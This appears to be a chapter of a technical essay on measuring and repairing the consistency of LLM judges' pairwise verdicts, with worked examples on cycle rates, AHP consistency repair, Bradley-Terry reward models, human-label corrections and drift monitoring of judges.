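Consistency is more useful for identifying a very poor judge than for choosing between good ones. Without the outlier Gemma 3 4B, the correlation between intransitivity and accuracy in Brocai and Becker's data weakens from −0.61 to −0.35, though the correlation between consistency on far pairs and accuracy falls only from +0.90 to +0.85. The jury had a similar outlier in Llama 3.2 3B, whose rank correlation with human scores on the summaries averaged 0.18, compared with 0.26 to 0.47 for the other seven judges. Among judges of similar quality, the link can disappear. The three judges that Jahan and colleagues tested agreed with people about equally often despite very different violation rates.

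## Does forcing judgments to be consistent make them better?

Among judges that see the same items, the more consistent ones sometimes rank the items better, because noise causes both contradictions and errors. But an overseer who tries to improve a judge's verdicts by removing the contradictions may leave the underlying errors in place.

An overseer can make a judge's verdicts consistent in four main ways. The first three are to ask the judge again and keep the new verdicts if they no longer conflict, to use an algorithm to alter verdicts until they fit a single order, and to drop the verdicts that conflict. The fourth is to choose a format that prevents contradictions, such as the scoring system of Bang and colleagues, which calculates every comparison from one number per criterion.

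Search engines that use language models to rank documents offer several examples. *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking* (2025) lists some of their methods, including pooling several models' verdicts, repeating the comparison with the documents in a different order, and sorting. Sorting can rule out contradictions. If a judge prefers A to B and B to C, an efficient sorting method puts A above C without asking the judge to compare them, so it would miss a preference for C over A.

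### The same circle, repaired four ways

Even with three items, these repairs affect accuracy differently. Suppose the true order is A, B, C, and a judge gets each comparison wrong 30% of the time, independently. As calculated earlier, 21% of such triples are circular.

| Repair | Cycle rate | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 30.0% |
| Ask all three questions again until the answers fit an order | 0% | 26.5% |
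| Drop all three verdicts in each circle | 0% | 26.5% of those left |
| Reverse one verdict in each circle, chosen at random | 0% | 30.9% |
| Ask about two random pairs, and about the third only if its order is still open | 0% | 30.9% |

Every repair reduces the cycle rate to zero, but two of them lower the share of wrong verdicts and two raise it. Reversing a random verdict in a cycle raises it because most cycles contain one wrong verdict and two right ones. For a judge with an error rate of *e*, a verdict picked at random from a cycle is wrong with probability (1 + *e*)/3, which is below one half for any judge more accurate than chance. The two-question format has the same effect because it overrides the judge's third answer whenever that answer would have completed a cycle.

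Asking again helps in this example only because the judge's errors are independent each time. A language model often repeats its errors, as the single-model juries showed, so asking again may produce the same three answers and the same circle.

### A repair that removes a correct verdict

With more items, the other comparisons can help to identify the odd verdict. A common method is to reverse as few verdicts as possible to remove every circle. This works well if errors are rare and independent. If a judge is wrong 10% of the time, its verdicts are nine times as likely under a ranking that requires one reversal as under a ranking that requires two.

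The method can fail when errors have a common cause. The five answers from the word-count example, ordered from the longest, A, to the shortest, E, contain 5, 1, 3, 0 and 2 factual errors. The overseer wants the most accurate answer. Suppose the judge prefers the longer answer in every pair except A and E, where it prefers E because A's many errors outweigh its length. In the table, a 1 means that the row's answer beat the column's.

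| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | – | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | – | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 1 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

The repair takes three steps:

1. Find the circles. There are three: A-B-E, A-C-E and A-D-E.
2. Look for the fewest reversals that break all of them. All three circles contain E's win over A, and no other verdict belongs to more than one. Reversing that single verdict is therefore enough.
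3. Reverse it, so that A beats E. The verdicts now fit the order A, B, C, D, E.

The repair raises ζ from 0.4 to 1, but it reverses a correct verdict, because E was more accurate than A. The judge was right on four of the ten pairs before the repair and three after it. Its verdicts now rank the answers by length.

Ratios allow a gentler repair that spreads the correction over the whole matrix. In an earlier example, the judge rated A twice as good as B, B three times as good as C, and A only four times as good as C. One repair is to calculate the geometric-mean weights, which are 0.56, 0.32 and 0.12, and replace each ratio with the one the weights imply. The ratios become 1.75, 2.62 and 4.58. The first two now multiply to give the third, so the consistency ratio (CR) falls from 0.016 to 0.

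If the true ratios were 2, 3 and 6, the repair moved the wrong ratio closer to the truth and the two correct ones away from it. The new ratios are calculated from the original weights, so the weights and the ranking stay the same, even though the CR is now perfect.

### Cars and cities

In an operations research study, *Are inconsistent decisions better?*, Linares (2009) asked graduate students to compare cars in pairs and then removed the intransitivities from their answers. He concluded that the revised answers represented the students' preferences no better, so removing intransitivities might not be worth the effort. Cavallo, Ishizaka and colleagues, in *Comparing inconsistency of Pairwise Comparison Matrices depending on entries*, add that there were 18 students, that an automatic algorithm made the changes and generated a new ranking, and that the conclusion rests on what most of the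 students said in a questionnaire.

Eighteen students are a small sample, and their rankings can't be checked because a preference between cars has no correct answer. The students were also judging results from an algorithm that had changed their answers without consulting them. Antoniades and Ishizaka (2014) report in *Experimental Evaluation of the Effectiveness of an Interactive Inconsistency Correction* that Linares himself suggested repeating the experiment with the decision maker involved in the corrections, as Saaty had originally proposed.

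In *Are inconsistent decision better?*, Ishizaka and Antoniades report on 62 participants who compared five ways of travelling to Gatwick airport and judged how close five British cities are to Portsmouth, a task with a known answer. If a participant's consistency ratio (CR) was above 10%, the software highlighted the most inconsistent comparison and invited the participant to change it. If the participant refused, the software moved on to the next most inconsistent comparison. Separately, an algorithm corrected the original answers. Participants then chose the ranking that best represented their view, without knowing how each one had been made.

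| | Original answers | Guided correction | Automatic correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the weights, cities | 0.047 | 0.045 | 0.070 |
| Participants for whom it was closest to the truth, cities | 18 | 6 | 7 |
| Participants who preferred it, cities | 12 | 18 | 4 |
| Participants who preferred it, travel | 12 | 13 | 14 |

Automatic correction pulled the weights towards one another and made them about 50% less accurate. Southampton, the nearest city, should have had a weight of 0.47, but the average participant gave it 0.42 and the algorithm lowered this to 0.34. Even so, all three sets of average weights put the cities in the right order.

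Guided correction improved the consistency ratio of everyone who needed it but hardly changed the weights. More participants preferred the guided ranking of cities than preferred the original, but the difference was not statistically significant. The guided ranking was the closest to the truth for only six people. Ishizaka and Antoniades concluded that the effort to reduce inconsistency was questionable, even with the participant's help.

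Gaul and Gastes (2012) likewise argue in *A note on consistency improvements of AHP paired comparison data* that adjusting comparisons to make them more consistent does not necessarily help in computing acceptable weights. In Grzybowski's example, the less consistent matrix had the more accurate weights.

### The case for guiding people as they answer

Some contradictions do matter, and the CR can miss them. Ishizaka and Siraj (2020), in *Interactive consistency correction in the analytic hierarchy process to preserve ranks*, give an example with five options and a CR of 0.07, which passes the 10% rule. The judge rates B twice as good as A, and B equal to E, yet rates A four times as good as E. The first two answers imply that E is better than A. This one contradiction decides which option comes first:

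| | Weight of A | Weight of B |
|---|---|---|
| All five options | 0.341 | 0.313 |
| Without E | 0.344 | 0.421 |

When all five options are ranked, A comes first, although the judge said B was better than A. Removing E, which was never a contender, puts B first. Ishizaka and Siraj think it unlikely that the judge really holds such contradictory views, so the judge should at least get a warning.

They propose giving it during the comparisons. With *n* items, *n* − 1 well-chosen comparisons imply all the others. The software accepts these and checks each later answer against the value they imply. Suppose a person has rated A twice as good as B and six times as good as C, which implies that B is three times as good as C. If the software allows a gap of 20% and the person answers that B is five times as good as C, the software explains the conflict, and the person has to change either that answer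 or one of the earlier ones.

Warning the person has a clear advantage over automatic repair, because they may know which answer was careless. It also explains the contradiction while the comparisons are still fresh. But Ishizaka and Siraj tested the method only on simulated matrices, to find how much disagreement the software could tolerate while keeping the CR below 0.1, so we don't yet know whether it leads people to better answers. Their 57% tolerance for five items can also miss some reversals. A person could rate A twice as good as B when their earlier answers imply that B is slightly better, and receive no warning. Ishizaka and Siraj recognise this and suggest a limit of 50% for such small ratios.

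Guidance also favours whatever the person said first. If the 5 was right and the 6 was wrong, accepting the suggested 3 replaces a correct answer with an incorrect one. Ishizaka and Siraj warn that people may give in to pressure from software that asks them to reconsider, though they are criticising systems that ask after all the comparisons are complete.

A language model could be even more likely to give in to pressure for consistency. Showing it its earlier verdicts adds no information about the items, and the easiest way to remove a conflict is to copy the earlier answer. Guidance about the task is more promising. When Feng and colleagues had judges write down their criteria before making any comparisons, the judges' verdicts changed less often with the order of the answers. Writing down criteria addresses a cause of the contradictions and still allows the judge to give circular verdicts.

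*Back to Blackwell* (2026) describes a similar change of format. A language model compared answers to 100 prompts, either considering a whole checklist at once or judging each item separately. Separate judgments reduced circular preferences but did not eliminate them. They also reduced the number of prompts on which no answer beat all the others. The two measures differ because a circle may involve only weak answers. An overseer who needs only the best answer can ignore such circles if one answer beats all the others.

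### Repairing language models' verdicts

The most successful repair by its own measure comes from Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CritLens*. Their system helps people choose products such as printers and hotels from online reviews. GPT-5.2 proposes criteria and compares their importance in pairs on Saaty's scale, and an algorithm repairs the matrices. Wu and colleagues tested the repair on 117 matrices from 20 decisions:

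| | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Matrices with a CR of at most 0.1 | 57% | 100% |
| Average CR | 0.105 | 0.007 |
| Highest CR | 0.404 | 0.037 |

The experiment measured only the consistency ratio (CR), so it does not show whether the repaired weights were more accurate or closer to what users wanted. Eight people also rated the system's ease of use and their trust in it, but those ratings do not measure accuracy either.

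The 100% pass rate is not very impressive, because the algorithm starts from a set of target weights. It computes the ratios those weights imply, rounds them to Saaty's scale and makes further changes if the CR is still above 0.1. Ratios computed from weights are consistent apart from the rounding, so the same procedure would produce passing matrices from random weights. The algorithm also seems to have rewritten many matrices that had already passed. The highest CR after repair was 0.037, so any matrix that began with a CR between 0.037 and 0.1 must have changed.

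In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Manan Gupta and Dhruv Kumar did measure accuracy. They had four language models compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. The table gives their results for coherence. The last two columns show how many of the 28 pairs of summarising systems each judge's overall ranking put in the same order as human ratings did. These counts are inferred from the published rank correlations.

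| Judge | Average cycle rate | Highest rate for one document | Pairs in the human order, by win rate | Pairs in the human order, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.8% | 3.6% | 22 | 23 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.4% | 7.1% | 24 | 23 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 2.2% | 14.3% | 23 | 23 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 4.1% | 30.4% | 15 | 15 |

The repair reversed as few verdicts as possible, as in the five-answer example. It corrected one pair for Llama, made one wrong for GPT-4o mini and made no difference for the other two. Gupta and Kumar explain that the verdicts contained too few circles for repair to change much. They also conclude that the circles were scattered noise, not a systematic bias, but four overall rankings of eight systems are too little evidence for that.

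Repairing inconsistent judgments may miss the main problem. Mistral's ranking agreed with people on 15 of 28 pairs, about what a random ranking would achieve, although only 4.1% of its triples were circular. Most of its disagreement with people therefore involved verdicts that were consistent with each other, which an algorithm that looks only for circles could not have corrected.

The averages also hid one document on which Mistral's verdicts were very inconsistent. Of its 56 triples, 17 were circular, more than the 14 that random verdicts would produce on average. That document accounted for about a quarter of all Mistral's circular triples on coherence. Repair would have turned these verdicts into a ranking that looked as orderly as those for the other 29 documents. Gupta and Kumar recommend sending such documents to people instead.

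### Training on consistent verdicts

Consistent data might still train a better judge, even if repair does little for a judge's existing verdicts. Yu and colleagues tested this with the filter described earlier. The filter finds groups of answers linked by circles and ranks the answers in each group by their number of wins. Answers with equal wins tie. It then keeps only the original verdicts that agree with the new ranking.

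In the five-answer example, the win counts are 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1. The filter would drop E's win over A. It would also drop the verdicts on A–B and D–E, because the judge picked a winner in each pair but the rebuilt order treats both pairs as ties. Two of the three dropped verdicts were correct, compared with only two of the seven that remain. The filter would therefore make the training data more consistent but less accurate.

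Yu and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on either filtered or unfiltered verdicts from Qwen2.5-Max. They measured non-transitivity as the share of answers in groups linked by circular preferences, using answers from models that had not supplied the training data. They measured agreement with people on about 650 questions that four annotators had each labelled.

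| Judge | Non-transitivity | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Small judge, all verdicts | 64.3% | 66.5% |
| Small judge, filtered verdicts | 50.5% | 67.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Max, the teacher | 68.0% | 68.9% |

Filtering lowered non-transitivity by almost 14 percentage points but raised agreement with people by only 0.6 points, or about four questions. An overseer who chose between the filtered judge and its teacher by consistency would have picked the filtered judge, which was much more consistent but agreed with people slightly less often.

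To check that the filter did more than shrink the data, Yu and colleagues also removed a random fifth of the verdicts. Non-transitivity stayed at about 60% on the matching test sets, while filtering reduced it to about 47%, so the choice of which verdicts to remove mattered for consistency. But they did not report how well the randomly trimmed judge agreed with people, so the 0.6-point change in agreement may not come from the filter.

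Some of the benefit may come from reducing position bias. Yu and colleagues asked for every comparison in both orders. When Qwen2.5-Max picked the answer shown first both times, its verdicts conflicted, and the filter always removes at least one of them. Training on fewer conflicting verdicts could be a real improvement, but an overseer could remove them without looking for circles.

Other researchers, including Wen and colleagues, use coherence to create labels from scratch. Consistency could not help their algorithm, described earlier, find the poems that mentioned the sun, because any ranking of the poems would have been consistent. The choice between rankings therefore depended on what the model already associated with good poetry.

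Consistency by itself can be a weak training signal. Their human annotators who compared blog posts also labelled 48 pairs for use as examples in a prompt. Those labels contained no contradictions, so a filter that removed only contradictions would have kept them all. But only 53.8% were correct, and prompting with them failed to draw out the model's much greater ability.

### What a reward model does with a circle

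A reward model gives each answer one score, so it makes its training data consistent whether or not anyone intended a repair. Suppose the data contain three verdicts: A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Training under the Bradley–Terry model looks for scores *r* that minimise this loss:

$$L = -\ln \sigma(r_A - r_B) - \ln \sigma(r_B - r_C) - \ln \sigma(r_C - r_A), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

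The three differences always add up to zero, so raising one lowers the others, and the loss is smallest when all three are zero. The reward model therefore does best by giving the answers equal scores, which makes every pair a coin toss. In practice, training on other data will leave small differences, such as scores of 0.31, 0.30 and 0.29. Choosing between the answers by score will then give the order A, B, C, with no circle.

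In the larger example, the reward model blurs the contradiction and also reverses a correct verdict. The judge compared A and E once and correctly favoured E. But Bradley–Terry scores for the five answers depend on how many comparisons each one wins, so A and B share the highest score and D and E share the lowest. The fitted scores therefore give A an 88% chance of beating E.

The contradictions don't appear in the trained model's output, but they raise its training loss. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the loss cannot fall below 0.69 per verdict, the same as for random guessing, whereas for three consistent verdicts it can fall almost to zero. However, a high loss doesn't necessarily mean the verdicts are contradictory, because noisy verdicts on close pairs also keep it high.

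A cycle check on the reward model will always find zero cycles, apart from ties, as it will for any judge that follows a single score. Only the original verdicts can show whether the judge contradicted itself, so an overseer who keeps only the reward model loses that evidence. Round-robin ranking also turns circular verdicts into single scores, but the overseer can keep the full table of verdicts along with the ranking.

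### When the index becomes the target

A low cycle rate is evidence of a good judge only if good judges are more likely than bad ones to have one. In the earlier illustration, 40% of bad judges and 2% of good ones failed a consistency test, so passing lowered the chance that a judge was bad from 50% to 38%. If an algorithm repairs the verdicts before the test, every judge passes, so the test no longer distinguishes good judges from bad ones and the chance stays at 50%.

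Training a judge for consistency removes some, but not all, of the evidence that a consistency check gives about its quality. Suppose training cuts the failure rate to 5% for bad judges and 1% for good ones. A failure would still be a strong warning, raising the chance that the judge is bad from 50% to 83%. But a pass would lower that chance only to 49%, because bad judges would now pass almost as often as good ones, even if training had not made their verdicts more accurate.

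People too can adjust their judgments to lower the index. In one of the case studies by Wu and colleagues, a management professor lowered a single ratio step by step while a display showed the contradiction shrinking, and stopped after the CR had fallen from 0.183 to 0.080. The display shows which ratio disagrees with the others, but not whether that ratio or the others were wrong.

Merely choosing between prompts by their cycle rates has a similar effect. In the prompt experiments by Xu and colleagues, an overseer who chose the prompt with the fewest contradictions would have asked GPT-4-Turbo for a direct answer, even though the order in which the answers were shown affected its verdicts less when it was asked to reason first.

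## How should an overseer use a consistency reading?

A cycle rate helps an overseer find faults in a judge if nobody has already tried to lower it. The calculation takes seconds. Most of the work is collecting comparable verdicts and finding enough correct answers to interpret the result.

### Collecting the verdicts

The same procedure works for checking one judge or comparing several.

1. Give every judge the same prompts and answers, with the same number of answers per prompt. The items should resemble those the judge will meet in use. For their trial tournaments, Pokharel and colleagues picked 30 cases that represented each priority band in proportion to its size.
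2. Before collecting any verdicts, fix the judge's prompt and settings and decide what counts as a tie. Anyone who wants to improve the prompt should do so on other items.
3. Ask about every pair in both orders, and do the whole exercise at least twice.
4. Save every verdict. For each pair, pick one of the two orders at random from the first run, and compute the cycle rate from those verdicts before merging, dropping or repairing anything.
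5. Count true circles separately from violations that involve ties.
6. Report how the circles are spread over the prompts as well as the average.

For 40 prompts with six answers each, this takes 2,400 calls per judge. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) puts the cost of a call to a strong judge at about $0.0016 for 600 tokens of input. At that rate, the calls would cost about $4 per judge, or perhaps twice that with longer answers, which is far less than human labels will cost.

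The spread matters because a judge with a low average cycle rate can still be inconsistent on some prompts. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, even Llama, the judge with the lowest average cycle rate for coherence, produced at least one cycle on a third of the documents. Gupta and Kumar recommend also reporting the share of documents with at least one cycle. This share rises with the number of answers per prompt, so comparing judges on it is fair only if they saw the same items.

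Pokharel and colleagues suggest running a small complete tournament before running a large one. They say that if ζ is low, the comparisons are inconsistent and more of them will not help, but if ζ is high and two runs still produce different rankings, the overseer needs more comparisons. Their advice for high ζ is sound. Their advice for low ζ is too strict, because more comparisons can still average out noise, as Qwen's repeatable rankings suggest.

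### Measurements to take alongside

The verdicts from this procedure also show how repeatable the judge is and how much position affects it. Accuracy needs outside evidence.

| What the overseer wants to know | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Whether the judge would give the same verdicts again | Agreement between runs, with the order of the answers unchanged |
| Whether position affects the verdicts | Agreement between the two orders within a run |
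| Whether the verdicts are right | Accuracy on pairs with known answers and on a random sample that people have labelled |
| Whether the errors would distort a ranking | Accuracy on close pairs and far pairs separately |

To see how much position contributes to the circles, the overseer can compute the cycle rate again after averaging the two orders. *Who can we trust?* does this averaging before it fits any ranking. If *p*<sub>AB</sub> is the probability that the judge picks A when A comes first, and *p*<sub>BA</sub> the probability that it picks B when B comes first, the averaged probability for A is:

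$$p'_{AB} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[p_{AB} + (1 - p_{BA})\right]$$

Averaging can turn a position-biased judge's circles into ties, so the number of ties should appear next to the new cycle rate.

A judge can score consistently across runs and still be inaccurate. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) had two small models score the same answers three times. Llama 3 8B was exactly consistent 97.3% of the time and Qwen2.5 7B 92.3%, but Llama's scores matched human ratings less well. For mathematics, the correlation with human ratings was 0.03 for Llama and 0.51 for Qwen.

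An overseer can build pairs with known answers from questions with checkable solutions, or by inserting an error into a copy of a good answer. Many of the pairs should have a better answer that is shorter or plainer, because a judge that favors length or formatting will fail those. The pairs should also resemble the real task, since a judge may be good at spotting arithmetic slips but poor at comparing essays.

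An overseer should report consistency on far pairs separately because, in Brocai and Becker's experiment, it predicted accurate rankings much better than the share of non-transitive triples did. Identifying far pairs usually requires human rankings. Brocai and Becker suggest that disagreement between annotators might be a cheaper way to identify close pairs, though they know of no systematic study of this. Close pairs still matter when an overseer has to choose between several strong models.

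### Making a few human labels go further

*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, tells evaluators to check automated judges against human judgments on a representative sample as a basic step. This official guidance draws on the work of AI institutes from ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union.

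Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends that people label at least 30 randomly chosen items for each system being compared, with 15 as the absolute minimum. None of those items should have been used to tune the judge.

Thirty labels are enough to start correcting a judge's bias, but not to measure its accuracy well. If a judge is right on 80% of pairs, the margin of error is about ±14 percentage points with 30 labels and about ±6 with 200.

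The simplest correction is to measure how much the judge overstates a model's win rate on a human-labeled sample, then subtract that amount from the judge's overall figure. Suppose a judge prefers a new model's answers in 58% of 1,000 comparisons, and people label a random 50 of them. In those 50, the judge chose the new model 30 times and people chose it 25 times, so the judge overstated its win rate by 10 points. The corrected estimate is 48%. If the judge and the people disagreed on nine of the 50, the margin of error is about ±12 points, compared with ±14 for the human labels alone.

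Arawjo recommends a refined version of this method, called prediction-powered inference, which gives the judge's verdicts more weight the better they track human ones. With *N*<sub>lab</sub> human labels among *N* items, and a correlation of ρ between judge and people, the result is about as precise as this many human labels would be:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N_{\text{lab}}}{1 - \rho^2\left(1 - N_{\text{lab}}/N\right)}$$

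Fifty labels among 1,000 items are worth about 81 labels when ρ² is 0.4. Arawjo treats 0.4 as the level to aim for and considers a judge with a ρ² below 0.2 not worth using.

The correction is necessary even when the judge agrees closely with people. In Arawjo's simulations, a biased judge with a Cohen's κ of 0.81, conventionally "almost perfect" agreement, produced false findings about 37% of the time instead of the intended 5%. In another constructed example, a new prompt improved written feedback by 1.5 points out of 25 but also made it shorter. Although the judge's agreement with human scores was high (0.83), it scored longer feedback higher by just enough to cancel the gain, so its scores showed no improvement.

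*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that correcting a sufficiently accurate judge's results can give more precise estimates than human evaluation alone. But *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrected estimates can become unstable when the labelled set is small, and that they depend on how representative that set is.

The overseer can also choose which items people label. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) shows that a study becomes more efficient if people rate more items of the kinds for which the model's ratings are hard to predict. The analysis then has to account for the uneven sampling.

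The reduction in labeling is larger when an overseer compares two judges. If both give the same verdict on a pair, both are right or both are wrong, so that verdict cannot affect the difference between their accuracies. People need to label only the pairs on which the judges disagree. If the judges disagree on a fifth of pairs, detecting a five-point difference in accuracy takes about 300 pairs but only 60 labels. Those 60 labels do not show how accurate either judge is, because they leave out every mistake the judges share.

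Gupta and Kumar propose a way to choose individual cases for human review. They use labelled examples to estimate how far a judge's score on a five-point scale tends to be from the human score, then attach a range to each new score and send cases with wide ranges to people. The width of the range correlated with the size of the judge's error at 0.58 across all their data, but at no more than 0.34 within any single quality, such as coherence or fluency. This is partly because, for a given judge and quality, the range depends only on the score. A 5 gets a narrow range because no higher score is possible, and a 3 gets a wide one, whatever the document. Prompts with many circles seem a better starting point for human review.

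### An invented example with two judges

In this invented example, an overseer has to choose between two judges. Each judge compares every pair among six answers to each of 40 prompts, which gives 600 pairs and 800 triples. A judge choosing at random would make about 200 of those triples circular, or five per prompt. Each judge also compares 200 pairs with known answers, taken from 200 other prompts.

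| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Circular triples, out of 800 | 24 (3%) | 64 (8%) |
| Coefficient of consistency, ζ | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Prompts with no circles | 26 | 14 |
| Prompts with five circles or more | 1 | 5 |
| Known-answer pairs right, out of 200 | 124 (62%) | 162 (81%) |
| Right when the better answer is longer, out of 110 | 104 (95%) | 92 (84%) |
| Right when the better answer is shorter, out of 90 | 20 (22%) | 70 (78%) |

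Judge A is more consistent than Judge B. Resampling the prompts gives intervals of about 1% to 5% for A's cycle rate and 5% to 11% for B's. Both are far below the 25% expected from a judge that chooses by coin toss.

Judge B is the better choice because it is much more accurate. Judge A's accuracy is 62%, with a margin of about ±7 points, and B's is 81%, with a margin of about ±5. The margin on the 19-point gap depends on how much the two judges' mistakes overlap, but it cannot exceed about ±10 points, so B's lead is very unlikely to be due to chance.

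The last two rows explain Judge A's low cycle rate. Judge A picked the longer answer in 174 of the 200 pairs (87%), although the longer answer was better in only 55%. Judge B picked the longer answer in 56%.

An overseer who had not thought of length could still have suspected a fixed rule by comparing each judge's cycle rate with its accuracy. Under the Bradley–Terry model with six evenly spaced answers, a judge whose only fault was noise would make about 22% of triples circular at Judge A's accuracy of 62%, and about 10% at Judge B's accuracy of 81%. Judge B's actual rate of 8% is close to the prediction. Judge A's 3% is far too low for noise alone, so most of its errors must be consistent with one another. This check assumes that the known-answer pairs are about as hard as the others.

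The kind of error affects what the overseer can do next. If repeated answers to a question were independent, asking three times and taking the majority could raise B's accuracy to at most 91% and A's to at most 70%. The second run will show whether B has much to gain, because many of its wrong verdicts will change if they are mostly noise.

When two judges are equally accurate on single verdicts, the more consistent one is not necessarily better, because more of its errors may be systematic.

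Before using B, the overseer should read the five prompts on which B did no better than chance. The answers may be almost equally good, or the instruction may leave B to choose between conflicting criteria. B's error rate of 19% might be tolerable when many verdicts go into one ranking, but not when a single verdict decides which household gets a flat.

### Readings and actions

No universal threshold separates a high cycle rate from a low one, so an overseer should compare a judge's rate with other judges' rates on the same items, or with the same judge's earlier rates. How accurate a judge needs to be depends on what its verdicts are used for.

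| Contradictions | Accuracy | Likely cause | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | High | The judge follows the intended standard, at least on these items | Use it, and keep checking a random sample |
| Few | Low | A fixed preference for length, formatting or another irrelevant feature; verdicts calculated from one score or already repaired | Find the rule with pairs in which it gives the wrong answer, then rewrite the instructions or replace the judge |
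| Many | High | Close answers, random error, or criteria that conflict on some prompts | Allow ties, average over both orders and more comparisons, and send the worst prompts to people |
| Many | Low | Strong position bias, unclear instructions, or a task the judge cannot do | Check order swaps and far pairs, fix the prompt if it is at fault, and otherwise replace the judge |

Accuracy well below 50% suggests that a script has recorded the verdicts backwards.

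A judge with few contradictions and low accuracy is the most dangerous kind, because an overseer who looks only at consistency will see nothing wrong. One with many contradictions but high accuracy may look worse on a dashboard but do less harm. If the overseer responds by tuning the prompt until the contradictions disappear, the judge could become consistent but inaccurate.

### Watching a judge over time

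A judge that passes today may behave differently next month because its provider has replaced the model behind the same name or a colleague has edited the prompt. The International Network warns that providers can also change how they serve a model in ways that affect its behaviour. It advises evaluators to record the model version, provider, prompts, settings and code version, and to keep the judge's full logs.

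The overseer should rerun the judge on a fixed set of items at regular intervals and track the cycle rate on that set separately from the rate on new material. If both rates rise suddenly, the judge, its prompt or its settings have probably changed. If only the rate on new material rises, the items are the more likely cause. For example, the models being compared may now be closer in quality.

A sudden fall in the circle rate needs just as much attention. The judge may have improved, or the new items may differ more in quality. But a new version of the judge may also have started using a simple rule, such as ranking by length, or someone may have added a step that repairs circles before the overseer counts them. If judge B's circle rate fell from 8% to 2% while its accuracy on known-answer pairs fell from 81% to 65%, an overseer who looked only at the circle rate would see an apparent improvement.

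Li used fixed items with human labels to distinguish changes in the judge from changes in the product it scores. The judge rescored one of 200 fixed items after every five positions in the stream of new material. Because the items and their labels never changed, a lasting shift in the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones had to come from the judge. Li tested the method on simulated streams built from real scores of chatbot answers. When Gemini 3.5 Flash silently replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, the method identified the judge as the source of the change in all 60 streams. With 50 items and one rescoring per 20 positions, it detected the change in only four.

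Li also gave the judge a stricter prompt, which lowered its scores and made the product seem to be getting worse. The method correctly attributed the drop to the judge in 110 of 120 streams.

The more often an overseer checks for a change, the greater the chance of a false alarm. Li found that running a significance test at the 5% level after every new observation, a common practice, raised an alarm in 75% of streams in which nothing had changed. An overseer who ran an independent test at that level every week would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Li's method lets an overseer check at any time while keeping the overall chance of a false alarm from the fixed items below 10%.

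Tracking the average gap can miss changes in a judge's scores, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. The two Gemini versions gave different correctness scores to about 30% of the answers, but the average moved by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. A cycle rate could help detect such changes, because a judge that has become noisier will usually produce more cycles even if its average score stays the same. Measuring accuracy on individual items would catch changes that affect neither the average nor the cycle rate.

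*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix monitored language models that judged short explanations of why a viewer might like a title. Each week, at least three people rated each of about 300 explanations, with extra weight on newer titles. The majority label served as the correct answer. The judge passed if its score against that label was no more than two standard deviations below the average rater's, both on the whole sample and on new titles alone.

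This standard adapts to difficult material, because raters disagree more on hard cases and the judge then gets more leeway. That leeway can be too large. If three raters score 90%, 92% and 94%, the judge needs 88%, but if they score 80%, 90% and 94%, it needs only 74%. However, the standard also gives the raters an advantage over the judge, because each rater helps decide the majority label.

The judge stayed within the limit throughout a five-week test, but reading the samples still revealed problems that the agreement scores missed. Some explanations compared stand-up specials that shared surface features but came from very different cultural contexts. Others met every required criterion but read oddly. When such problems recur, the team rewrites the guidelines for both people and judges, a change that no measure of drift could have shown was needed.

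### When nobody can supply the correct answers

The procedure depends on known answers, and it weakens when the task exceeds the overseer's ability. Human ratings may also measure the wrong thing. Brocai and Becker point out that teachers' opinions of how easy a passage is to understand are not the same as students' understanding of it.

An overseer can still draw some conclusions without knowing the correct answers. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) builds a warning system on the fact that two judges who disagree cannot both be entirely right. For pairwise verdicts with no true ties, exactly one judge is wrong in every disagreement. If two judges disagree on 20% of pairs, their average error rate is therefore at least 10%. It could be much higher, because they may also both be wrong on pairs where they agree.

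Shared mistakes are a particular danger on hard tasks. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) studied judges on questions where correctness matters more than style. According to *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026), its central result is that judges without a reference answer agree with human experts mainly on questions the judges could answer themselves. The 2026 paper also describes earlier work in which methods that use consistency to detect errors did worse than chance on questions where a model keeps giving the same wrong answer.

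Feng and colleagues offer another check that needs no labels. They had judges score each answer separately, then tested whether the higher-scoring answer also won when the same judge compared the two directly. The two methods often disagreed, and even GPT-5-Chat did poorly on the set of similar answers. A disagreement reveals a problem, but a judge that prefers longer answers in both formats would still pass this check.

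The overseer can get some evidence of accuracy by making the question easier. Someone who cannot judge a long technical argument may still be able to insert an error into a copy of it and see whether the judge prefers the original. This works only for errors the overseer can think of, and a judge may notice a clumsy edit without understanding the argument. The overseer can also test the judge on similar tasks with checkable answers, but that assumes the judge applies the same standard when nobody can check. For some decisions, such as which patients need urgent treatment, later outcomes may show which verdicts were right.
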